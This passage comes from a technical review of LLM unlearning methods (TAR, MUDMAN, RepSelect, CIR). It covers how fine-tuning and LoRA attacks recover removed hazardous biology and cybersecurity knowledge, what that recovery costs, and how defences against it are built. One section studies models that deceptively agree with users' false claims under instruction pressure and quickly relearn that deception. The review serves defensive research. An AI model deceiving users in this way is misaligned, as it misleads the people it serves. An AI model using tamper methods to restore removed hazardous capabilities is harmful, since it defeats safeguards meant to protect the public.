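They then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They used full fine-tuning throughout, at a learning rate of 0.00005 for up to 5,000 steps, so the results don't show what an adapter could do. The table converts the computing required into dollars at their assumed rate of $4 per hour for an H100 processor. It gives ranges because they tested the models only at intervals.

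| Parameters | Cost of recovering amino acid prediction | Cost of recovering mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The amino acid column covers viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, which took the most training. Proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens cost less to recover, about $4 to $6 for the 650-million-parameter model. Those from other human-infecting viruses cost at most $2.

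The compute required rose steeply with model size, partly because a larger model uses more compute per token. Larger models also needed more tokens, because filtering had left them further behind. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this requirement could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and studied a single model family, so the trend is uncertain. Their figures also leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are public.

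An earlier project described by Scale AI found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models trained on filtered data, and that common techniques can recover it. Filtering therefore doesn't guarantee that a capability is absent, since a model may pick up part of it from related material.

### What recovery cost measures

A relearning attack usually tests whether a capability returns after a fixed amount of training. Recovery cost instead measures how much training it takes to bring the model back to a chosen score, such as the original model's. This indicates how far the model is from having a usable capability, given a particular attack and particular data.

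Fine-tuning steps are a poor unit for comparing attacks because they vary in size. Che and colleagues' longest LoRA attacks used 50 steps of at most 4,096 tokens each, or about 205,000 tokens in total. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attack on the filtered models used 32,768 tokens per step. It had about 190 times as many steps as the longest LoRA attacks, but about 1,500 times as many tokens. Tokens and total compute are fairer measures, though even these comparisons depend on how relevant the text is.

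The number of training tokens a model needs to recover a capability is easier to interpret when compared with a control model. Suppose, hypothetically, that an unlearned model needs 200,000 tokens to regain its original score, and a similar model trained without the hazardous text needs 300 million to reach the same score. The ratio is about 0.0007, so the unlearned model almost certainly still had most of the knowledge. A ratio of 0.5 would suggest that much of it was gone, and a ratio near 1 that the model had little advantage over one that never learned it. The difference between suppressed and absent knowledge is one of degree, because even a model trained on filtered data knows some related biology and can learn the rest with enough training.

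Knowledge can remain in a model even when recovering it takes a lot of fine-tuning. TAR made some attacks fail by destabilising the training, but a longer warm-up removed most of that protection without changing the knowledge in the model. Any measured amount of fine-tuning is an upper limit on what recovery requires, because someone may find an attack that needs less. Evaluators should therefore search over training settings before comparing these amounts, and try data that doesn't contain the missing facts.

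A control helps with that second test too. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. Most of this apparent recovery of hidden viral knowledge came from getting better at the task in general. When they gave the unfiltered model the same training, it improved too and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the gap shrank by only about a fifth.

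Recording the whole course of an attack gives more information than a single figure for how much effort the attack took. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score for tamper resistance. A test only at step 1,000 would rate two models as equal if both had lost their safeguards by then, even if one lost them gradually and the other suddenly after ten steps.

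Comparing the curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning might also help distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. Restoring suppressed knowledge may take only a small change to the model, so a low-rank adapter should do nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Learning hundreds of millions of tokens of new material could exceed the adapter's capacity, in which case full fine-tuning would do better. *Deep Ignorance* used both methods on filtered and unfiltered models, so separate results for each method would be a first test.

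## Training against an adversary during unlearning

Most unlearning methods use gradient descent, which changes the weights with the largest gradients most. This works while the model still shows the unwanted behaviour. Once the behaviour stops, the weights that produced it barely affect the output, so their gradients are close to zero and training hardly changes them. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods relying only on backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, deactivate unwanted capabilities without removing them. It gives DPO as an example, and the rank-16 relearning attack described earlier reversed all of DPO's unlearning.

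Some researchers therefore train a second version of the model, the adversary, to show the behaviour again. They calculate the unlearning gradient on the adversary and apply it to the main model. The adversary can be a full copy of the model or the main model with a temporary adapter attached, in which case the adapter is a LoRA adversary.

### A toy case

The problem is easiest to see in an invented model with only two weights, u and v:

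output = sigmoid(u) × v

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), rises from 0 to 1 as u increases. Here v stores the unwanted content and u works like a gate that lets it through. Unlearning tries to reduce the output to zero, and the gradients are

gradient on v = sigmoid(u)

gradient on u = v × sigmoid(u) × (1 − sigmoid(u))

Suppose the gate u starts at 0 and the content v at 10, so the output is 5. The gradient is 2.5 on u and 0.5 on v, so training lowers u much faster than v. With small steps, v is still about 9.3 when u reaches −6. The output is then 0.02, which looks like successful unlearning, but anyone who moves u back to 0 gets an output of about 4.6.

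At u = −6, the gradient on v is about 0.0025. With a learning rate of 1 and u held fixed, removing the remaining content would take about 3,750 steps. An adapter that adds 6 to u raises the gradient on v to 0.5, about 200 times larger, so removing the content takes only 19 steps. When the adapter is detached, u returns to −6, but v stays close to zero, so reopening the gate no longer restores the content.

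Multiplying the whole gradient by 200 would instead mostly close the gate further, because at u = −6 the gradient on u is about nine times the gradient on v. An optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately could avoid this in the toy case. A real network also has billions of weights and many ways to compute the same answer, so only experiments can show how much the problem matters there.

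### TAR's training loop

TAR, the safeguard from the previous section, uses a full copy of the model as its adversary. A talk about *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes the method as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. TAR borrows from meta-learning, which usually looks for weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but it looks for weights from which an attacker's training will fail.

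For hazardous knowledge, the procedure in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* is:

1. Apply an initial safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on an attacker's data for 64 steps.
3. At the copy's weights, calculate the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss, which is lowest when the copy is as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text.
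4. At the main model's weights, calculate the gradient of a retain loss, which preserves its predictions and activations on harmless text.
5. Update the main model with both gradients, discard the copy and return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 5 run 750 times. For biology, each update to the main weights θ is

θ ← θ − η(4 × gradient at the attacked copy + gradient of the retain loss)

where η is the learning rate. Applying a gradient from one set of weights to another is an approximation. The attacked copy has weights θ + δ, where δ is the change made by the simulated attack. An exact calculation would have to follow how a small change in θ alters all 64 steps of the attack, which is very expensive for a large model. TAR treats δ as a constant, just as the toy case treats the 6 that the adapter adds to u. To save more computing, it takes gradients at several points along one simulated attack instead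 of running a separate attack for each.

The choice of loss matters a lot. When the developers maximised the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to sharply increase that loss in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Maximising uncertainty eventually obstructed the attacker throughout all 64 steps. The developers also compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and found that longer ones gave longer protection.

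They also tested the two stages separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the last column averaged over many fine-tuning attacks.

| Version | General knowledge | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
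| Both stages | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

With adversarial training alone, the model scored 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after, so fine-tuning on hazardous text made it worse at answering hazardous questions. In the toy case, removing v through the adversary also removes it from the main model, but here the main model kept much of the knowledge and lost the ability to benefit from the attacker's training. TAR therefore seems to work largely by obstructing the attack, as the outside re-tests also suggested.

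Obstructing the attack is still a reasonable aim. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives theoretical examples in which a model contains no information about the removed data but recovers in a single training step. It concludes that guaranteeing tamper resistance also requires constraining how the attack's training unfolds. But a defence built on simulated attacks may depend on which attacks its developers thought of. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to attackers who trained first on harmless text and then on biology, reaching 58.7% on average. Adding a 64-step version of this attack to the training loop reduced the average to 29.7%.

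### MUDMAN, line by line

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a different reason why adversaries help. They hypothesise that ordinary unlearning only deactivates harmful circuits, the groups of weights behind a behaviour, so backpropagation can no longer locate them. Training an adversary would reactivate the circuits, so unlearning could continue to erase them. The researchers present this as a guess and didn't trace any such circuit inside a model.

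MUDMAN stands for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization. Let w be the main model's weights, a the adversary's weights, and m a running average of the gradients on the retain set. The constant μ sets how slowly that average changes, and the three learning rates are α₁, α₂ and α₃. The algorithm is:

1. Set m to zero.
2. At regular intervals, replace a with a fresh copy of w.
3. Draw one batch of text from the retain set and one from the forget set.
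4. Calculate the gradient of the main model's prediction loss on the retain batch, and set m ← μm + (1 − μ) × that gradient.
5. Update the main model to preserve its other abilities: w ← w − α₁m.
6. Train the adversary to predict the forget batch: a ← a − α₂ × the gradient of its prediction loss.
7. Calculate g, the gradient of the unlearning loss, on the adversary with the same forget batch.
8. Normalise it: g ← g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
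9. Apply disruption masking, which sets an entry of g to zero if its sign differs from that of the same entry in m.
10. Update the main model: w ← w − α₃g, then return to step 2.

In most experiments, the unlearning loss is the prediction loss with its sign reversed, so the same batch trains the adversary towards the behaviour and the main model away from it. TAR completes a whole simulated attack before each update, whereas MUDMAN alternates between the two models at every step. Sondej and colleagues found that alternating worked better.

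Here are steps 8 and 9 with invented numbers for three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning gradient | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| After normalisation | 0.23 | −0.31 | 0.92 |
| Running average m | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After masking | 0.23 | 0 | 0.92 |

The original gradient has length 0.13, so normalisation divides each entry by 0.13. Unlearning would lower weights 1 and 3, which should also slightly lower the loss on the retain set. It would raise weight 2, which should increase that loss, so masking blocks the change. Masking is meant to prevent such damage, whereas many unlearning methods allow it and repair it by training on the retain set. However, the gradients' signs are a reliable guide only for small steps and for text that resembles the retain set.

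Normalisation keeps unlearning going when its gradients shrink late on. On a model with 14 million parameters, Sondej and colleagues unlearned Python programming, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, and then tried to restore it with further training. The final loss on Python was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with it. A higher loss means the skill was harder to restore.

### How much the adversary contributes

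Sondej and colleagues compared methods on three models with 14 million to about one billion parameters. They unlearned either Python or biology, put each model through a fixed amount of relearning, and searched hundreds of settings for every method. The relearning was fine-tuning without an adapter. They also tried relearning with LoRA, but the results varied too much from run to run, probably because some adapters' random starting values happened to work better than others. The main results therefore don't show how well MUDMAN resists an attack with an adapter.

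They report that MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR. They tested an adapted version of TAR that used MUDMAN's single loop and left out the initial safeguard. Leaving out the safeguard may not have hurt TAR much, since in its developers' tests the version without it scored almost the same after attacks. But those tests used a model about eight times as large as the largest one in this comparison, and TAR may do worse in a training loop it wasn't tuned for.

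Disruption masking accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage. Meta-learning clearly helped lower WMDP biology scores on Llama-3.2-1B, but in some other comparisons MUDMAN did about as well without it. Meta-learning didn't help at all when Sondej and colleagues tried to make a model unlearn cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse. They suggest that cruel tendencies may be "shallower" than skills and knowledge. In that experiment, the choice of unlearning loss made the biggest difference.

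A simpler experiment gives the dormant-circuit hypothesis some support. Before unlearning, while the model still had the behaviour, Sondej and colleagues calculated gradients over the forget set once. They then applied these stored gradients repeatedly, with masking but no adversary. At first this worked about as well as full meta-learning, but later it fell behind, apparently because the stored gradients no longer matched the changed model. Gradients taken while the behaviour is active therefore seem useful, and an adversary can supply new ones as the model changes.

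Another of their explanations is in tension with the hypothesis. MUDMAN worked best when it changed only the weights that control whether MLP neurons activate. Sondej and colleagues suggest that this prevents relearning because backpropagation can't update the weights of an inactive neuron. If so, dormancy protects a circuit from the attacker as well as from the unlearning method, and leaving it dormant might sometimes be enough. They recommend Deeb and Roger's test with separate facts to find out whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach, but they didn't run it.

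### An adapter in place of the copy

The appendix to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* reports trials in which the adversary was a LoRA adapter attached to the main model instead of a full copy of it. The adapter generally did worse than the full copy but was sometimes competitive, and Sondej and colleagues still consider it an option when memory is limited. They ran these trials on the 14-million-parameter model with Python as the forget set and don't report the adapter's rank, so the results are weak evidence about adapters in models hundreds of times larger.

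The memory saving is also limited, because MUDMAN already copies only the weights it intends to change. For these weights, it stores the adversary's version, the unlearning gradient and the running average m, and an adapter replaces only the adversary's version. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the matrices that control the MLP neurons have about 1.9 billion weights in total, or 3.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A rank-8 adapter on those matrices needs about 9 megabytes, but the unlearning gradient and m still need 3.8 gigabytes each.

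A second advantage of the adapter is that unlearning updates to the main model also change the adversary, because the adversary's effective weight is W + (α/r)BA. A full copy keeps the old weights, so its gradients are based on an outdated model until the algorithm replaces the copy. Sondej and colleagues tried to give full copies the same benefit by moving them slightly towards the main model at each step. This looked promising on Python but was unreliable on other data sets, so they dropped it from the final algorithm.

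Sondej and colleagues also trained several LoRA adversaries at once, in case the gradients from a single adapter reflected its own quirks. With the same total compute, several adapters did no better than one. They suspect that each adapter had to repeat much of the same learning, which left less training for each. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) later used a LoRA adversary that is trained for one pass and discarded after unlearning.

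### Unlearning deceptive answers

Training against an adversary can also target behaviour that appears only in certain situations. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (September 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of their examples involve a model that knows an answer but agrees with a user's mistake because its instructions tell it to keep the user happy. When asked plainly which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942, the DeepSeek model answered Darwin. When it had the instruction and the user suggested Sydney, it agreed.

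The simplest successful method trained the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure, with all unlearning done in rank-16 LoRA adapters. Deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% on the DeepSeek model. But when Tang and Khanna continued training the adapter on just ten deceptive answers, most of the deception returned. Measurements inside the models suggest this happened because the unlearned models still detected the pressure, and the training had mainly added an opposing shift in the late layers, which a few training steps could cancel.

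To make the change last, Tang and Khanna added an attack-aware term modelled on TAR. At each step, it simulates an attacker by training the adapter for 16 steps towards the deceptive answer. At the resulting weights θ₁₆, it calculates the gradient of

4 × (loss on the honest answer with pressure + loss on the honest answer without pressure)

and applies that gradient to the adapter as it was before the simulated attack. Each training step took about 15 seconds instead of 1.5, so a run of 500 steps took about two hours instead of 13 minutes.

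The next table compares this method with the same honesty training on the same examples but without the attack-aware term. The attacker continued training the adapter on deceptive answers to questions that neither method had used. Each figure is the percentage of test questions on which an automatic check found the model asserting the user's false claim in at least one of three answers. Before unlearning, this percentage was 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for the DeepSeek model.

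| Deceptive examples | QwQ, without term | QwQ, with term | DeepSeek, without term | DeepSeek, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 75.8 | 3.7 | 82.5 | 9.7 |
| 25 | 79.5 | 67.4 | – | 33.0 |

The term made a large difference at ten examples, but by 25 examples most of the deception had returned on QwQ and some of it on the DeepSeek model. Doubling the simulated attack to 32 steps didn't stop the deception from returning on QwQ.

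These attackers trained the same adapter that held the unlearning. Someone who downloads a released model will usually find that adapter already merged into the weights and will have to attach a new one. Tang and Khanna also tested new adapters, training them on deceptive examples from the forget set. On QwQ with the attack-aware term, a new rank-64 adapter trained on ten examples produced deception on 3.7% of questions, but a new rank-16 adapter trained on 25 examples produced it on 80.2%. On the DeepSeek model, the same two attacks produced deception on 19.4% and 13.6% of questions.

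The low figure for QwQ after ten examples isn't good evidence that the attack-aware term works. A merged QwQ without the term also showed little deception after a fresh rank-16 adapter was trained on ten examples (2.2% and 3.3% in two runs), but the rate reached 88.3% after 25. A fresh adapter probably starts slowly because its matrix B is initially zero, whereas an attacker who continues training the old adapter has no such delay. An evaluator who stopped after ten examples could mistake this delay for resistance.

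The protection also depended on the attacker's learning rate. When the attacker continued training the old adapter on ten examples at three times the simulated rate, deception rose to 72.9% on QwQ and 49.5% on the DeepSeek model. Varying the rate during the simulated attacks reduced these figures to 37.7% and 32.0%. Directly lowering the probability of the deceptive answers, without simulating an attacker, also protected against training on ten examples at the usual rate. The simulation may therefore not justify ten times the computing in this case.

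Both forms of protection made the models worse at following harmless instructions from the system prompt, the operator's text telling a model how to behave. QwQ followed 89.4% of these instructions after training without the attack-aware term and 70.6% after the same training with it. The DeepSeek model's rate fell from 64.2% to 45.0%. Tang and Khanna's preferred method, PACT, avoids most of this damage by training the model to mention the pressure before answering honestly and to keep following harmless instructions. But PACT has no protection against relearning, and Tang and Khanna haven't yet combined it with the attack-aware term.

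## RepSelect: bringing out a behaviour with an adapter in order to remove it

Simulating an attack before every update makes unlearning slow, and Tang and Khanna's protection weakened when the attacker used more examples or a different learning rate. Sondej and colleagues published RepSelect in June 2026, a year after MUDMAN. It uses an adversary only once. The researchers train a LoRA adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour, calculate one gradient with the adapter attached, then discard the adapter and change the model in a single step.

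### The algorithm

RepSelect changes only the MLP matrices. The procedure is:

1. Attach rank-8 adapters to these matrices and train them to predict the forget set, for one pass through the data. The model's own weights stay frozen.
2. Go through the forget set again with the adapters attached but no longer training. For each of the model's own matrices W, add up the gradient G of the unlearning loss, which is the prediction loss with its sign reversed.
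3. Remove the adapters.
4. Find the 512 strongest directions in each G and damp them, on both the input side and the output side.
5. Update the model once: W ← W − αG, where α sets the strength of the unlearning.

Frozen weights still have a gradient, although training doesn't use it. With an adapter attached, the effective weight is W + sBA, and a small change to W changes the effective weight by the same amount. Step 2 therefore finds how to change W to suppress the behaviour while the model is showing it. Without the adapter, the weights behind a dormant behaviour would receive almost no gradient, as with the closed gate in the earlier toy case.

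*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* proposes that MUDMAN's adversary brings back capabilities that unlearning itself has hidden. RepSelect makes only one update, so its adapter can only help with behaviour that was already dormant in the original model.

Sondej and colleagues chose a single update because short runs kept doing best in their searches for good settings. Longer runs suppressed the behaviour more before an attack, but the suppression held up less well afterwards. A single update is also easy to adjust, since they can store it and try it at several strengths without repeating the training.

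The RepSelect paper reports that one run takes 5 to 20 minutes, compared with a median of 5 hours for popular methods. The comparison is uneven because the 5 hours cover a search over 30 settings. In the same search, RepSelect took a median of 3.6 hours and the other methods took 4.9, or about 7 minutes per run compared with 10.

### What a weight gradient contains

Each token in the forget set contributes one simple matrix to G. Let a be the activation that enters a layer at token t, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. Then

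G = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

where gaᵀ, the outer product, is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in g times the j-th number in a.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and two tokens come from different hazardous facts. The first token has a = (3, 1) and g = (1, 0), and the second has a = (3, −1) and g = (0, 1). Their outer products add up to a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first input is 3 for both facts, so it might represent their common subject, while the second input differs between them. A plain unlearning step would change the weights on the first input three times as much as those on the second.

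Something similar happens in real models. Sondej and colleagues calculated the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B and compared it with the gradients for other sentences. The cosine similarity was as high as 84% for other countries' capitals, but only about 50% for the same fact in German or Spanish, and 7 to 10% for statements such as "water contains hydrogen". Unlearning the fact about Paris in English would therefore affect the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain more than its knowledge of the Paris fact in another language.

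MUDMAN was designed to limit such damage by blocking changes to individual weights. In the capitals example, blocking whole rows and columns instead reduced the damage to another capital from 33% of the useful effect to 5%. RepSelect applies the same principle to directions that can combine many rows or columns.

### How the damping works

Any matrix can be split into pairs of an input direction v and an output direction u, each with a strength s called a singular value:

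G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

RepSelect takes the k strongest pairs, with k = 512 by default. If s_min is the smallest strength among those k, the damped version of an activation a is

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − s_min/sᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ

where the sum runs over the k pairs. This keeps a fraction s_min/sᵢ of the activation along each direction. Directions outside the top k stay as they were. The researchers treat the output gradients in the same way, and because G is a sum of outer products, they can apply both corrections to G directly.

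Suppose k is 3 and the strengths are 10, 5 and 1.

| Strength in G | Fraction kept on each side | Strength after damping one side | Strength after damping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damping one side makes the three directions equally strong, and then damping the other side reverses their original order of strength. In the two-fact example, the change to the weights on the common input is at first three times as large as the change to the other weights, and ends up a third as large.

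Results improved as the researchers raised k, the number of damped directions, to 128, and changed little between 128 and 1,024, so the exact value isn't critical. The damping itself is essential, because without it the same gradient step unlearned little before it disrupted the model too much.

### Why the leading directions are a poor place to unlearn

Sondej and colleagues give two reasons for damping the strongest directions: harmless text uses them too, and an attacker's fine-tuning tends to restore them.

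The RepSelect paper tested how much harmless text uses the same directions as hazardous text by recording activations in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten strongest directions for hazardous biology accounted for 4.5% of the variation in ordinary biology text, more than the 3.6% for the hundred directions ranked 301 to 400. Many of the strongest directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", or even to "the", while the weaker ones responded to narrow facts. Changing one of the strongest directions therefore affects a lot of harmless text.

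The same measurements don't support the paper's stronger claim that leading directions "are not forget-specific at all". The ten strongest directions held 19.3% of the variation in the hazardous text, 4.3 times their share for harmless text. At the bottom of the top 400, the ratio was 1.4. Relative to harmless text, then, the leading directions are more distinctive of hazardous text than the weaker ones are. Changing them does a lot of damage because they matter so much for all biology text, which is a separate issue from how specific they are to hazardous text.

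To test the second reason, the researchers simulated an attacker who trained on the forget set for 50 steps. They measured how much of each weight change within the 400 analysed directions, by squared size, lay in the top 50. An even spread would put 12.5% there. The share was 34% for the attacker, 33 to 41% for other unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. In Qwen3.5-9B, it was 50 to 62% for the attacker and the other methods, and about 4% for RepSelect.

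A proof in the appendix turns this into a bound. If unlearning avoids the top k directions completely, and the attacker's change is proportional to G, then the share of the attacker's change that overlaps with the unlearning is

(the sum of sᵢ² for i > k) / (the sum of all sᵢ²)

With strengths of 10, 5 and 1 and k = 2, that is 1/126, or 0.8%. Both conditions are idealised, because RepSelect damps the leading directions without removing them, and an attacker can choose other data or another way of training. Little overlap also does not guarantee protection, since a model may regain a skill without exactly reversing the change that suppressed it.

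An experiment that confined the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time supports the choice of weak directions more directly. Updates in weaker bands generally suppressed the behaviour more before the attack, and less of it returned during the attack. For animal abuse on the Qwen model, updates in stronger bands suppressed more at first, but that suppression was easier to undo.

A separate paper, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offers an explanation of why this might work. It analyses CIR, the 2025 method on which RepSelect builds, and finds that unlearning mostly changes a model's dominant components, which relearning restores first. CIR can be understood as moving the changes to directions that relearning reverses slowly. The analysis assumes that the directions CIR removes align with those that the attacker's training restores fastest, and it predicts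 only that recovery will take longer.

The length of the attack could matter a lot. For example, if each training step hypothetically undid 10% of the remaining change in a strong direction and 1% in a weak one, 50 steps would leave 0.5% of the first change and 61% of the second, while 500 steps would leave less than 1% of either.

### The tests

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion weights for each token. They tried to remove hazardous knowledge, facts about ten real people (from the RWKU benchmark), and two unwanted tendencies.

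| Data set | Examples for unlearning | Examples for the attacker | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 567 | 282 | 95 |
| WMDP computer security | 894 | 447 | 149 |
| Facts about real people | 801 | 400 | 164 |
| Encouraging animal abuse | 371 | 371 | 128 |
| Sycophancy | 250 | 250 | 200 |

For WMDP, the researchers followed Deeb and Roger's approach of attacking with one set of facts and testing on another. They unlearned paraphrases of all the questions, gave the attacker paraphrases of half, and tested the model on the other half. The attacker fine-tuned for ten passes through the data, and they recorded the result of the most successful pass.

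The researchers compared RepSelect with five methods: gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. Every method had the same limit on disruption. They used KL divergence to measure how far the unlearned model's word predictions had moved from the original's on 128 Wikipedia passages, and stopped once it exceeded 0.01.

The main score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the correct or harmful answer. For example, an answer with two tokens at 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.2. Measured after the attack, RepSelect lowered this score by 4 to 40 times as much as the best other method across all 15 combinations of model and data set, with a median of 10 times. An earlier version of the paper, listed at the ICML conference, reported 4 to 50 times on four models and two data sets.

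### What the ratio hides

A ratio of 40 can mean that RepSelect removed a lot or that the best alternative removed almost nothing, so the table gives the actual probabilities, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP biology. The row labelled "weaker directions only" is an attack designed specifically against RepSelect.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
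| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Compressing weights to four bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Compressing weights to eight bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning in weaker directions only | – | – | 2.7 |

After fine-tuning on hazardous facts, RepSelect's score was 13.0 percentage points below the original model's, a gap 6.5 times as large as NPO's 2.0 points. RepSelect did well, since the attack recovered only 1.8 of the 14 points that unlearning had removed. Fine-tuning on harmless text recovered almost nothing, whereas Łucki and colleagues had undone most of RMU with only ten unrelated examples.

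NPO had removed only 2.3 points before the attack, so its poor result mostly reflects how little it unlearned within the disruption limit. The researchers report that most of the other methods barely unlearned at all at a typical setting. They repeated this comparison with limits from 0.003 to 0.3 to see how much the limit mattered. RepSelect's score after the attack fell from 7.7% at the strictest limit to 0.5% at the loosest, while every other method stayed above 11.0%. RepSelect kept its lead, but each method used settings chosen for the 0.01 limit, which may have worsened the other methods' results at looser limits.

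RepSelect also lost much more MMLU accuracy at the loosest limits. It scored 68.7 to 70.4% with limits up to 0.03, compared with 71.3% for the original model, but only 61.4% and 49.4% at the two loosest limits. A limit close to the standard one is therefore the realistic choice.

The researchers also had the model write its own answers and measured the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in them. After the attack, the share was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect. On this measure, RepSelect's reduction from the original was 3.7 times as large as NPO's. A model that never learned the facts can still match some words by repeating the question, so without such a model's score it is unclear how much of the remaining 16.9% reflects knowledge.

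The effect on tendencies was smaller. RepSelect lowered the probability per token of an answer encouraging animal abuse by 13%. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, making a 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). But that applies only to one exact wording, which already had a chance of roughly 1 in 10⁴⁰ at the original model's probability of about 16% per token, and the model can express the same cruelty in many other ways. Counting harmful answers in text the model writes freely would better measure whether the tendency is gone.

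The ratios reported in this line of work have shrunk before. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* claimed that CIR reduced accuracy after an attack 80 times as much as the best alternative on biology and 30 times as much on computer security. The tests differ too much to compare these results directly with RepSelect's, but ratios this large are always sensitive to how little the alternative achieved.

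The choice of alternatives also matters, because the five don't include TAR or MUDMAN, which both train against an adversary. But Sondej and colleagues added one method designed to resist relearning, a version of NPO that moves the weights a step towards relearning before each update. On Llama and WMDP biology, it scored 15.6% after the attack, slightly worse than ordinary NPO.

### How much the adapter contributes

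Sondej and colleagues repeated the main tests without the adapter. This made little difference on the two WMDP data sets. On the other three, the method lost 14 to 66% of its gain, which is how much it reduces the probability of the unwanted answer after an attack. A 13% reduction, for example, would shrink to between 4% and 11%.

They attribute the difference to the original model's default behaviour. The model already answers questions about biology and computer security, so an adapter has little to bring out. It usually suppresses harmful tendencies, so the relevant weights are mostly inactive until an adapter reactivates them. The results of fine-tuning attacks on the original model fit this explanation. The attack raised its WMDP biology score only from 16.0% to 16.8%, while the same kind of attack visibly raised its animal abuse score.

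The account doesn't explain the RWKU result as easily. The adapter helped there too, although RWKU covers knowledge about famous people, and models aren't trained to hide most such facts. One possible reason is that the RWKU forget set consists of passages, not single sentences. A model may know the facts in a passage without being ready to reproduce them in that context, and the adapter would then bring them out, though nobody has tested this.

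The adapter trains on the forget set, so it may also teach the model something new. An evaluator would have to rule this out, but RepSelect doesn't, because it needs only a useful gradient. If the adapter does teach something new, the gradient may partly target weights that matter only while the adapter is attached, and that part of the update would be wasted.

A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B tested how much the gradient depends on how the adapter is trained. The researchers measured how much the gradient's 50 strongest input directions overlapped with those found without an adapter and with those found using the default adapter. The loss columns show how well the model predicts the forget set with the adapter attached, and lower is better.

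| Adapter | Overlap with default, biology | Overlap with default, sycophancy | Overlap with no adapter, biology | Overlap with no adapter, sycophancy | Loss, biology | Loss, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.42 | 2.05 |
| Default (rank 8, one pass) | – | – | 49% | 51% | 2.64 | 1.33 |
| Default, other random start | 90% | 93% | 47% | 50% | 2.63 | 1.33 |
| Rank 2 | 92% | 88% | 48% | 49% | 2.63 | 1.34 |
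| Rank 32 | 89% | 91% | 47% | 49% | 2.62 | 1.31 |
| Learning rate ÷ 3 | 81% | 83% | 48% | 52% | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| Learning rate × 3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% | 11.82 | 7.30 |
| Two passes | 87% | 88% | 46% | 47% | 2.55 | 1.25 |
| Four passes | 77% | 78% | 44% | 44% | 2.43 | 1.17 |

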